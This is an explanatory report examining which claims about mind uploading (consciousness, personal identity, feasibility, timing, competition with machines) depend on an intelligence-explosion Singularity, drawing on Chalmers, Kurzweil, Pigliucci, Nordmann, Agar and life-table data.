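# Does the debate about mind uploading depend on a technological Singularity, and how likely is one within a lifetime?

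## What the Singularity, mind uploading and "one lifetime" mean

Mind uploading is the idea of copying or moving a person's mind to a computer, with the aim that the person continues there. The technological Singularity is the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth of intelligence. Neither has happened. Writers on the future often present uploading as one of the things people will get once the Singularity comes. This raises the questions of whether the debate about uploading depends on a Singularity and how likely one is within the lifetime of someone alive today.

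The questions need separate answers because evidence on one does little to answer the other. Philosophers of mind can study whether a computer copy of a brain would be conscious without predicting what AI companies will build by 2040. The chance of a Singularity depends mostly on how AI research speeds up as machines do more of it, and would be much the same if uploading were impossible. Timing is also a separate question, because someone may be nearly sure that a Singularity will come eventually and still think it unlikely before 2100.

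### Senses of "Singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, as in division by zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. The philosopher David Chalmers credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the technological use in a 1983 opinion article. The word has since come to cover several ideas, which Chalmers (2010) sorts into loose, core and strict senses in *The Singularity*.

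In the loose sense, a Singularity is any period of accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. This definition is so broad that it arguably covers the arrival of the railway and of the internet.

In the strict sense, a Singularity is a point at which machine speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines running on the latest hardware. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years. If each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. Chalmers points out that physics as currently understood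 does not let such a process run forever, so a Singularity in this literal sense will not occur.

The core sense, which lies between these, is an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more capable one. It doesn't require an explosion in speed or anything to become infinite. Chalmers adopts this sense, and this report uses "Singularity" in the same way from here on. A Singularity in this sense is possible but not certain, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is.

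The core sense of the Singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A passage that Vinge later quoted includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

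Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as the defining feature of the Singularity, which he also described as a point where "our models must be discarded". He was less specific than Good about what would reach superhuman intelligence first. Besides computers that "wake up", he listed large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

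The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the word, uses it differently. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, growth rates stay finite, though they look vertical to unenhanced people. He also describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he makes the merger part of the definition. He predicts that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and writes that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity".

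That choice of words matters because, if merging with machines is part of what "Singularity" means, the Singularity brings minds partly onto computers by definition. This doesn't show that an intelligence explosion in Good's sense would do so. Likewise, a date that Kurzweil gives for his Singularity is not a prediction of when Good's intelligence explosion would happen.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the Singularity

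Forecasters predict dates for several milestones that are easy to confuse. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument for superintelligence has a separate premise for each step, so a critic can accept one and reject the next: that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

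The first milestone, human-level AI, could exist for a long time before anything more intelligent follows. Chalmers gives the example of an emulated brain, a computer model of a particular brain. A perfect emulation would count as human-level AI, but improving the accuracy of emulation would not make it cleverer than the original brain. Running it faster would not obviously help either. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight.

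Superintelligence also differs from the Singularity, because superintelligence is a level of ability and the Singularity is a way of reaching it. Human researchers might build superintelligence through slow, ordinary work over a century or two, without machines taking over the design of their successors. That would be an enormous event, but not an intelligence explosion. Chalmers notes that a self-amplifying process could in principle start below human level, with a system far less capable than people overall but good enough at improving itself, although he knows of no clear example.

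According to the jacket of Kurzweil's 2024 book, AI will pass human levels by the end of the 2020s, superintelligence will follow in the 2030s and the Singularity will occur by 2045. A survey's estimate for human-level AI is therefore not an estimate for a Singularity. The definition of "human-level" also varies between surveys, sometimes enough to change the estimated date by decades.

### Mind uploading and its forms

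Uploading would rely on whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation succeeds if it behaves like the original, but an upload succeeds only if the person survives the process, which might conceivably not happen even with a perfect emulation.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his longer article, describes how the process might go in three forms.

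In **destructive uploading**, technicians freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a model that simulates how neurons behave, and run it. The original brain does not survive. Chalmers reports a common view that this form of uploading may become feasible first.

**Gradual uploading** replaces the brain a piece at a time. In the most discussed version, tiny devices enter the brain and each attaches to one neuron. The device learns to imitate the neuron's responses to its inputs, replaces it once the imitation is good enough, and moves on to another. The processing may run on a computer outside the head, connected by radio. By the end no biological neurons remain, but there was no moment at which the person stopped and a copy started.

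**Nondestructive uploading** leaves the original brain intact. The same devices might in principle record what every neuron does without replacing any, or a scanner might record the activity of neurons and their connections from outside the skull. Such a scanner would resemble today's functional magnetic resonance imaging scanners, which track brain activity, but would record far finer detail. Chalmers wrote that no technology of that kind was on the horizon. If the method worked, the biological person and the upload would both exist, and each could claim to be the original person.

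He also mentions that an operator might start the upload immediately after the scan or store the data and start it years later, and that "reconstructive" uploading would rebuild a mind from records of the person.

All of these forms raise the questions of whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. The second question remains even if the upload is conscious, because an identical twin with exactly the same thoughts would still be a different person.

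Neither problem affects the argument for a Singularity. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a machine could copy everything a brain does and still have no mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside when he argues for an intelligence explosion. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that produce superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. The objection is harder to set aside for someone about to have their brain frozen and sliced, since the upload might have no mind.

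### Conditional and unconditional claims

Much of the confusion about uploading and the Singularity comes from mixing conditional claims, about what would be true if something happened, with unconditional claims that it will happen, or will happen by some date.

Someone can accept that a drive to the airport will take two hours if the bridge is closed without accepting that tomorrow's drive will take two hours. The first claim is conditional, and anyone with a map can check it. To judge the second, which is unconditional, they also need information about whether the bridge will be closed tomorrow.

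Chalmers argues at length that if a computer duplicated the working of every part of a brain, the upload would be conscious. This claim is conditional, and he says he is assuming that such duplicates are possible in order to ask what would follow. The claim that people will upload themselves by 2060 is unconditional, and philosophical arguments about consciousness could not establish it.

A little probability shows how the two kinds fit together. Write S for a Singularity before some date and U for working uploads before the same date. Then

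P(U) = P(U given S) × P(S) + P(U given no S) × P(no S).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a Singularity by the date is 50%, and that the chance of uploading is 40% if a Singularity comes and 10% if it does not. The overall chance of uploading is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 25%. The formula also separates two claims that people tend to confuse. If uploading *needs* a Singularity, the 10% becomes zero, whereas if a Singularity *brings* uploading, the 40% rises close to 100%. A person can believe either claim without the other, and neither implies a value for P(S).

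Some claims that sound unconditional depend on a condition. Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence "before too long, absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. That condition is reasonable in a philosophical thesis, but a forecaster has to account for the chance of wars and bans, and will usually arrive at a lower probability.

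### One lifetime

"Within a lifetime" here means within the years that a person of a given age has left according to current official life tables, assuming no medical breakthrough. Believers in a Singularity often expect it to bring much longer lives, but any extra years would come after it happened, so it would be circular to count them when judging whether it will arrive in time.

For an adult, the relevant figure in a life table is remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years for people who have reached a given age. The most familiar figure, life expectancy at birth, is the average length of life for a newborn, so it includes deaths in childhood, youth and middle age that a 60-year-old has already escaped. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years for the United States, and the following remaining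 life expectancies at older ages.

| Age now | Average years left | 79.0 minus age |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| 40 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 19.0 |
| 80 | 9.4 | −1.0 |

Subtracting a person's age from 79 underestimates their remaining life expectancy by less than a year at age 20 and by more than four years at 60. At 80, it implies that the person is already dead.

These are period tables, which show how long people would live on average if the death rates of a single year, here 2024, never changed. A cohort table instead follows people born in the same year and lets death rates change as they age, using projected rates for future years. The UK Office for National Statistics bulletin *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) gives the example of twins who are 26 in 2026. The sister has 58.0 years left on average by the period method and 62.6 by the cohort method,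 while the brother has 54.3 and 59.2.

The extra four or five years come from ordinary progress, since the statisticians' main projection has death rates at most ages eventually falling by 1.1% a year. It doesn't assume a cure for ageing, so both kinds of table meet the condition that no breakthrough is assumed. The period figures are the baseline here, though they probably underestimate young people's lifespans slightly.

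Either way, the figure is an average. Some of today's 40-year-olds will die next year and a few will live past 100. A Singularity 45 years from now would come too late for the average 40-year-old American, but many others would live to see it.

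## Which claims about uploading depend on a Singularity

To find out whether a claim about uploading needs a Singularity, suppose that there will never be one and see how much of the argument for the claim is left. In the formula for P(U), this means setting P(S) to zero. People who write about uploading make at least five kinds of claim:

- An upload would be conscious.
- An upload would be the same person as the original.
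- Uploading is technically possible.
- People alive today will be able to upload.
- People will have to upload to keep pace with machines.

Chalmers is a good test case because he touches on all five and takes the prospect of a Singularity seriously. In 2014 the editors Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick reprinted his discussion of uploading as a separate chapter of *Intelligence Unbound*, without the arguments for an intelligence explosion that preceded it in his 2010 article. Most, but not all, of the discussion stands without them.

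### Would an upload be conscious?

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs to be conscious. Biological theorists hold that it must be made of living tissue. Functionalists hold that it needs only the right causal organization, meaning which parts affect which others and how, so a silicon system with that organization would also be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but nobody knows how neurons produce it either, so this is no reason to favour neurons.

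In his main argument, he imagines gradual uploading and assumes that each artificial part responds to its inputs exactly as the old part did. At every stage the result is a "functional isomorph" of the original brain, a system with the same causal organization in a different material. The person therefore goes on behaving as before, which includes saying that they are conscious. Three things could happen to their consciousness along the way.

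Consciousness could vanish suddenly, when the engineers replace one particular neuron. But they could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and the same question would come up for each step. Either the loss is gradual, or a tiny fragment of a neuron makes the difference between full consciousness and none. Chalmers finds the second option extremely unlikely.

Consciousness could fade. At some stage the person would then see only in black and white, say, while reporting the usual colours and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a conscious being in normal working order could be so wrong about its own experience.

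The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays throughout. He concludes that this is by far the most plausible and that a full upload would be conscious.

A two-part commentary on this argument, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that the step against fading may presuppose the functionalism it is meant to support. That worry seems fair. If silicon takes over the job of producing speech, a biological theorist will expect the speech to continue unchanged whatever happens to the experience. The biological theory therefore predicts the mismatch between speech and experience that Chalmers finds implausible. His argument makes that theory uncomfortable to hold but doesn't refute it.

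The argument and the objection to it would each be just as strong if there were never a Singularity. The argument's premises are about what neurons do and how experience relates to function, and they don't depend on when the replacement parts are made or who designs them.

### Would it be the same person?

On this question Chalmers sets out two arguments with opposite conclusions.

The pessimistic argument starts from nondestructive uploading. Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday and left his brain intact, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, with a right to Dave's possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. Now suppose the technicians had destroyed the brain. DigiDave would be just as he is in the first case. If he isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.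 The conclusion is that Dave dies in destructive uploading.

An optimist can answer that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if not. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply that draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed a person whose two brain hemispheres end up in two different bodies. That person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but might survive as both in the sense that matters. Dave might likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave.

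Chalmers's optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading, in which engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month for 100 months. After the first month he is surely still Dave. If each month's system is the same person as the previous month's, the fully uploaded system is Dave too. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to identify the month in which Dave died. Because the steps can be made as small as the engineers like, the critic may have to hold that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Chalmers then shortens the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds, until it is hard to say why replacing the whole brain instantly would be different.

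A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, so Dave slowly dies during the process. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages allow the person to survive. A ship plausibly remains the same ship if its crew replaces its planks one at a time, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a different ship.

He points out that the two arguments can't both be sound. He instinctively leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

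Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that destructive uploading could put a person in Australia at one moment and in the United States the next, without their passing through the places in between, which objects don't do. Chalmers answers that Yale University moved to New Haven in the eighteenth century and could have done so instantly by decree. Universities are objects in some sense, but a reader may well think that persons are a different kind of object.

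None of this depends on a Singularity. The reasoning is the same whether Dave is uploaded in 2050 or 2950, and whether his doctors are people or superintelligent machines. *From Carbon to Silicon*, a Caltech thesis (Taveira, 2025), poses the problem in an even simpler setting. Someone mortally wounded in a car crash has hours to choose between a brain scan, with the upload controlling a new body, and a dangerous brain transplant into another body. The patient needs a theory of personal identity to decide which option offers survival, but doesn't need a theory of how technology will develop.

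### Is uploading technically possible?

Both discussions assume that engineers could make functional duplicates of the parts of a brain. Chalmers states that the main condition is that the brain's working is computable, meaning that a program could reproduce how each part responds to its inputs. A functional isomorph is possible if all of the brain's working is computable, but no computer can run one if any part is not.

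The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield has objected that neurons are not fixed components, because they change constantly in response to experience. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the chemistry behind those changes, which adds a lot of detail but no new kind of obstacle. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe. But an upload only has to match the brain to within roughly the level of the brain's own background noise, so that it behaves as the person might have, even if not exactly as they would have.

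These questions are about neurons and computers, and their answers don't depend on whether machines ever take over the design of machines. But "possible" has two meanings. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. Uploading could be physically possible but too intricate for human engineers ever to achieve unaided. In practice, it would then depend on machines far more capable than people.

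Chalmers does not think that brain emulation depends on a Singularity, since he expects human science to achieve it within centuries. The exception is reconstructive uploading, which would recreate someone from video, their writings and other people's memories of them. He relies on a superintelligent AI to fill in what those records leave out. Without one, he has little argument that such scanty records would be enough.

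### Pigliucci's reply

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2014) responded to Chalmers in the same volume. The abstract of his response, subtitled *A Philosophical Counter-Analysis*, places the dispute "within the context of the Singularity event". According to the second part of the IEET commentary, his objections are about minds and persons.

Pigliucci first criticizes computationalism, the theory that mental processes, including conscious ones, are computations. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an early champion of the theory who came to think it fits only specialized "modular" processes and not "global" ones, among which Pigliucci counts consciousness. He also objects to a common use of the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine, which is a simple idealized computer, can carry out any procedure that someone could in principle follow by purely mechanical rules.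 This does not imply that a Turing machine can do whatever any physical system, including a brain, can do. A year earlier, Pigliucci (2013) had made the same objection on his blog to people who treat the thesis as a mathematical proof of computationalism.

He is right that the thesis doesn't prove this, but the argument from gradual replacement doesn't use the thesis. An objection to the assumption that the brain's parts are computable challenges the claim that uploading is possible, but not the inference that an upload would be conscious.

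Pigliucci also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer model of rainfall isn't wet, and a model of photosynthesis doesn't turn sunlight into food. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but adds that a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer, unlike being wet, is a matter of organization. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers uses the argument from gradual replacement to support the comparison with computing. That argument won't persuade someone who thinks it assumes that biological theories are false.

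Another objection is that neurons have to grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals, and few materials could do all that. Pigliucci says that only experiment could show whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. This is a good reason not to be confident that uploading would work, but it isn't a reason to think it impossible, since engineers may just not know how to do it yet.

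On identity, he argues that if two procedures differ only in that one destroys the original, the destructive one is suicide or murder. This is the same as the pessimistic argument about Dave. As IEET points out, it doesn't apply to gradual uploading, the case Chalmers rests his hopes on.

These objections would be just as strong if a Singularity were certain next year. A superintelligence might design much better silicon, but that wouldn't help if consciousness requires biology. Later critics make similar objections. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) argues that the real problem is the assumption that a mind reduced to an abstract pattern could still be one particular mind, distinct from others. Wang argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that consciousness is tied to energy-consuming processes in a specific physical system,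 which copying can't transfer. If these critics are right, uploading wouldn't let a person survive, because the upload would either lack consciousness or have a consciousness of its own.

### What philosophers think

Most professional philosophers who have given an opinion side with the pessimists. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, whose results they report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 1,785 who completed it, about 1,000 answered a question on mind uploading, which the questionnaire explained as "brain replaced by digital emulation". Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27.5% "survival", while 18.4% gave some other answer.

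The figures don't show why people chose as they did. Someone could answer "death" because they think the emulation would have no experiences, or because they think it would be conscious but a different person. The split was much closer on a related question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. A teletransporter makes a biological body, so at least some philosophers seem to have doubts about the digital part in particular, though the two questions didn't have the same set of respondents.

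The survey shows that people can take a position on uploading without taking one on the Singularity, which the question did not mention. The majority could be wrong, and Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The question was also compulsory for only a random sixth of respondents, and the rest could skip it.

### Will people alive today be able to upload?

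Claims about people alive today depend on timing, because even if uploading is possible and preserves the person, it may come too late for them. Chalmers acknowledges that he may die before any kind of adequate technology arrives.

Chalmers expects that by the end of this century scientists will simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters for intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. That comes to roughly the year 2300, while the average 20-year-old American has about 60 years left. He calls these seat-of-the-pants figures based on conservative assumptions, and they are for reproducing human intelligence, not for copying a given person.

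Anyone who thinks living people will upload needs a reason to expect much faster progress than Chalmers does. A Singularity is one possible reason, but ordinary neuroscience might also go better than he expects. He mentions a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom which suggests that brain emulation may be possible within decades, though he is a little sceptical. If the report is right, some people now alive might upload even if no machine ever designs its successor. AI systems that only helped with brain scanning could also make this possible. People willing to take a chance on brain preservation could wait longer for the technology.

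Without a Singularity, the claim is weaker but not ruled out. The probability of uploading falls from P(U) to P(U given no S), which in the previous section's made-up example is a drop from 25% to 10%. The actual size of the drop depends on how much one expects from neuroscience alone.

### Will people have to upload to keep pace?

Chalmers opens his chapter by saying that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Near the end, he imagines having to choose between uploading and staying in a body that is "increasingly slow".

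The argument that people should upload to compete with machines depends on machines becoming far more capable than people. Without such machines, a person might still want to upload to avoid dying. The competition argument depends on superintelligence but not on an intelligence explosion, because superintelligent machines that humans developed slowly would give people the same reason to upload, with more time to think about it.

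An accurate emulation is no smarter than the brain it copies, so Chalmers assumes that people would go on to enhance their uploads. This raises the question of identity again, because the enhancements could leave someone with an entirely different kind of mind. He thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives if the changes come one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

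The case of Dave does not depend on the chapter's opening, so even a reader who thinks that machines will never overtake people has to address it. The opening could easily give the impression, though, that the whole chapter is about the Singularity.

### "If it were done"

The claims about consciousness and identity start with an "if", and their meaning depends on which kind of "if" it is. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If nobody ever uploads, then "if anyone uploads, they will survive" and "if anyone uploads, they will die" are both true. On this reading, a sceptic who is sure that uploading will never happen would have to agree with both the optimists and the pessimists, and there would be nothing to argue about.

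Philosophers dispute whether the everyday "if" works like this. Either way, the problem doesn't arise if we say instead that if someone *were* to upload, they *would* survive. To judge this claim, we imagine a situation in which someone uploads, changing only what is needed to bring that about, and consider whether they would survive. The claim can be false even if nobody ever uploads, just as engineers can disprove a builder's claim that a bridge would collapse if a tank drove over it, even if no tank ever does.

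The imagined situation has to be specific enough to judge. "If someone were to upload" leaves open whether the process is gradual or destructive, and whether the copy reproduces every relevant detail of the brain or only an outline of it. Optimists and pessimists may disagree partly because they fill in these details differently.

### Nordmann's objection

The most serious objection to this way of arguing is that it begins with a hypothetical and then treats it as if it were real. Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, when ethicists were debating radical life extension and direct links between minds and machines. He noticed sentences that introduce a technology as merely possible in the first half, then treat its consequences as needing attention now in the second. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

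In one of his examples, about immortality, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this gets shortened into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its chances of success. In another example, patients who spelled out words through a brain–computer link went from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. The draft minutes of a workshop included a projection that their speed would match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at the same rate. Nordmann worries that readers used to exponential growth in computing will treat that condition as already met.

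He thinks this does harm for two main reasons. It passes off thought experiments as forecasts, and it uses up ethical concern, which he regards as scarce, on things that may never happen while technologies already in use go unexamined. His example is deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain alter patients' movement and mood. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians discussed what to do only after satisfying themselves that the trend was real.

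Nordmann also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine being something other than what they are. If that were right, it would count against the story of Dave as well. But it fits poorly with another part of his paper, where he defends far-fetched philosophical scenarios, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, and recommends asking people whether they would choose their own body and mind if they were free to. He says philosophers take such cases seriously enough to learn from them without believing them. The arguments about consciousness and identity are acceptable by that standard.

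The charge of diverting attention is harder to answer. Chalmers has replied to a similar charge from Drew McDermott and Daniel Dennett, who thought that other subjects, such as environmental catastrophe and dependence on the internet, mattered more than the Singularity. He points out that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He says that if there is even a 1% chance of a Singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

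This is a good answer to anyone who wants no speculation at all. Such a strict rule would also keep ethicists out of some decisions, because people have to decide whether to fund or restrict research before they know if it will succeed. But the reply relies on a probability of 1%, which is only an assumption. Whether a hundred people is too many or too few depends on how likely the event is and how much good their thinking would do. Anyone who wants to go from a thought experiment to a recommendation therefore still needs the evidence about the "if" that Nordmann demands.

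Armin Grunwald, in his contribution to the debate over nanoethics, accepts speculation on two conditions. Those who speculate must make clear what kind of knowledge about the future they are claiming, and they must not present the result as applied ethics. He calls speculation that meets these conditions "explorative philosophy". The story of Dave fits that description, but advice to someone deciding this year whether to pay for brain preservation does not, because that person needs some idea of how likely uploading is.

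## How an assumed Singularity changes the decision to upload

Whether someone should upload depends partly on how likely they are to survive it, which is a question for philosophers and neuroscientists. It also depends on how good an upload's life would be compared with the life they would otherwise have had. Nobody can compare the two without some idea of what technology will be able to do by then. Advice about uploading therefore usually relies on a forecast, even if it seems to be only about rational choice.

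An argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar contains two such forecasts. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) leaves open whether people could survive uploading, but concludes that trying it is unlikely ever to be rational, even for people who are fairly confident that uploading works.

### Searle's Wager

Agar calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after John Searle, who argues that a computer could behave like a person without having a mind. Searle imagines being locked in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in response to the ones people pass in. The people outside get sensible answers, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He thinks computers are in the same position, because they also manipulate symbols by following rules.

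The "wager" comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that people unsure whether God exists should try to believe, because the possible reward is infinite. Agar likewise treats the unsettled question of whether computers can think as a bet. Someone who uploads is betting on Kurzweil's view that they can, while someone who refuses is betting on Searle's view that they can't. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain, and the bet has four possible outcomes.

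| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is the same person | Searle is right: the upload has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | A. The person lives, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows | B. The person lives, with the same enhancements, and has avoided death |
| **Upload** | C. The person lives, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | D. The person is dead, and a mindless machine has taken their place |

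People who refuse to upload live the same life whether or not computers can think, so only those who upload are gambling. Agar imagines a person who is 80% sure that computers can think. That person could reasonably defend the view in a debate, but would still have to give Searle a 20% chance of being right. Agar holds that a 20% chance, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

The table leaves out the possibility that an upload is conscious but is somebody else. If someone is 80% sure that an upload would be conscious, and 50% sure that a conscious upload would be them, their estimates imply only a 40% chance of surviving.

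### The two forecasts

People sometimes accept surgery with a higher than 20% risk of death when they would be worse off without it, so that risk alone doesn't rule out uploading. Agar also has to show that people who refuse to upload would have good lives, and that successful uploads wouldn't be much better off.

The reward for uploading depends on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves at an ever faster rate. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres per second and electronic ones at up to 300 million, so Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to think thousands to millions of times faster than brains do, and to keep improving. Most of the extra intelligence in outcome C would have to come from those improvements, since accurate copying adds none. If progress stayed slow, an upload might gain a longer life and freedom from disease but little else.

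Whether people who refuse to upload will live well depends on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thinks there is a good chance that people alive today will reach it and live for a thousand years in their own bodies. Agar doesn't endorse this prediction. His argument requires only that escape velocity is likely to come before uploading, so that people offered uploading will already be healthy and have a great deal to lose. He thinks uploading is the harder problem because it requires a complete neuroscience and perfect knowledge of how to turn everything relevant in the brain into computation.

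This reason isn't very strong. Technicians who copied a brain part by part would need accurate models of neurons, but they might not need to understand how the whole brain produces thought. A Singularity would also make the order harder to predict, since superintelligent machines might solve both problems within a few years of each other. A Singularity should improve medicine too, so it would make both uploading and refusing more attractive.

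### The decision in numbers

To see how much depends on these forecasts, suppose that death has a value of 0, life without uploading a value of *a*, and life after successful uploading a value of *c*. The units can be years of good life, adjusted for how much the person wants them. If the overall chance of survival is 80%, uploading is worth 0.8 × *c* + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8*c*, and refusing is worth *a*. Uploading is then the better bet only if *c* is greater than 1.25*a*.

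Two imaginary people could agree on the 80% but face different choices. One is terminally ill with a year left, and would have 40 good years as an upload. The other lives after medicine has reached longevity escape velocity and expects a thousand healthy years without uploading, while a successful upload would be worth 1,100.

| | One year left | A thousand healthy years left |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing (*a*) | 1 | 1,000 |
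| Value of successful uploading (*c*) | 40 | 1,100 |
| Value of the bet (0.8*c*) | 32 | 880 |
| Better choice | Upload | Refuse |
| Chance of survival needed to break even (*a*/*c*) | 2.5% | 91% |

These two people could agree about everything in the philosophy of mind and still be right to make opposite choices. The dying person has reason to upload even if they think it will probably kill them. If they put their chance of survival at only 27.5%, the share of surveyed philosophers who favoured "survival", uploading would have an expected value of 11, compared with 1 for refusing.

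Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with untreatable diseases if it arrives well before escape velocity. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) thinks nobody knows what makes an experience one person's rather than another's, so nobody can be sure of surviving an upload. Agar treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason to refuse, but Gäb answers "Probably yes" for a patient on the last day of life, because that patient has nothing to lose.

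The choice is less obvious for a healthy person without escape velocity. The average 40-year-old American has 41 years left. If an upload would last for 100 good years, the bet is worth 80 years, so by the formula, they should upload immediately. But the same person could live out most of the 41 years and upload near the end, for an expected total of about 121 years. Waiting has risks, such as sudden death or dementia, but it will often be the better plan. A commenter in *Ray Kurzweil and uploading*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Agar's article, expects that any uploading will either leave the brain intact or take place after death. If so, few people would face the wager as Agar describes it.

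### How much better would an upload's life be?

The figure of 1,100 in the example reflects Agar's claim that the huge gains Kurzweil promises would add little subjective value. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because $100 million isn't a hundred times as good for them as $1 million. Similarly, people with enhanced biological brains would already live long, healthy lives and learn languages easily. Agar thinks they would have few desires left that only uploading could satisfy. Radical enhancement might even be worse by their own standards, since it could stop them caring about their children.

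For someone with a thousand good years ahead, uploading becomes the better bet once *c* exceeds 1,250. Agar's argument therefore works only if an upload's life, with perhaps millions of times the intellect, is worth at most 25% more than an enhanced biological life. That could be true for many people, but it is a guess about what they would want in circumstances nobody has experienced.

Agar also suggests that the reward could increase the risk. Much of the brain's quickest processing, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, is unconscious. If a thought has to last for some minimum time to be conscious, a mind that ran a million times faster might have no conscious thoughts at all. Slower circuits would avoid the problem but remove much of the motive for uploading. This is speculation, but it shows that someone who assumes a Singularity can't simply increase *c* and leave the 80% unchanged.

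Leaving the original brain intact would remove the risk of death, but Agar advises against that too. He expects the copies' powers to grow exponentially while ordinary people's hardly change, and he doubts that the two groups could live together on stable terms. This advice depends on accelerating progress even more directly than the wager does, because copies that never improved would be much less of a threat.

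### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

In one version of the wager, from his book *Humanity's End*, Agar wrote that a probability above zero that Searle is right "is all that the Wager requires". In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2011) objects that this version can't guide action, because a rule against doing anything that might cause death forbids too many actions. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary of the debate for IEET, gives crossing the road as an example. The rule would also forbid the brain implants that Agar recommends as a safer kind of enhancement, since replacing parts of the brain might end consciousness.

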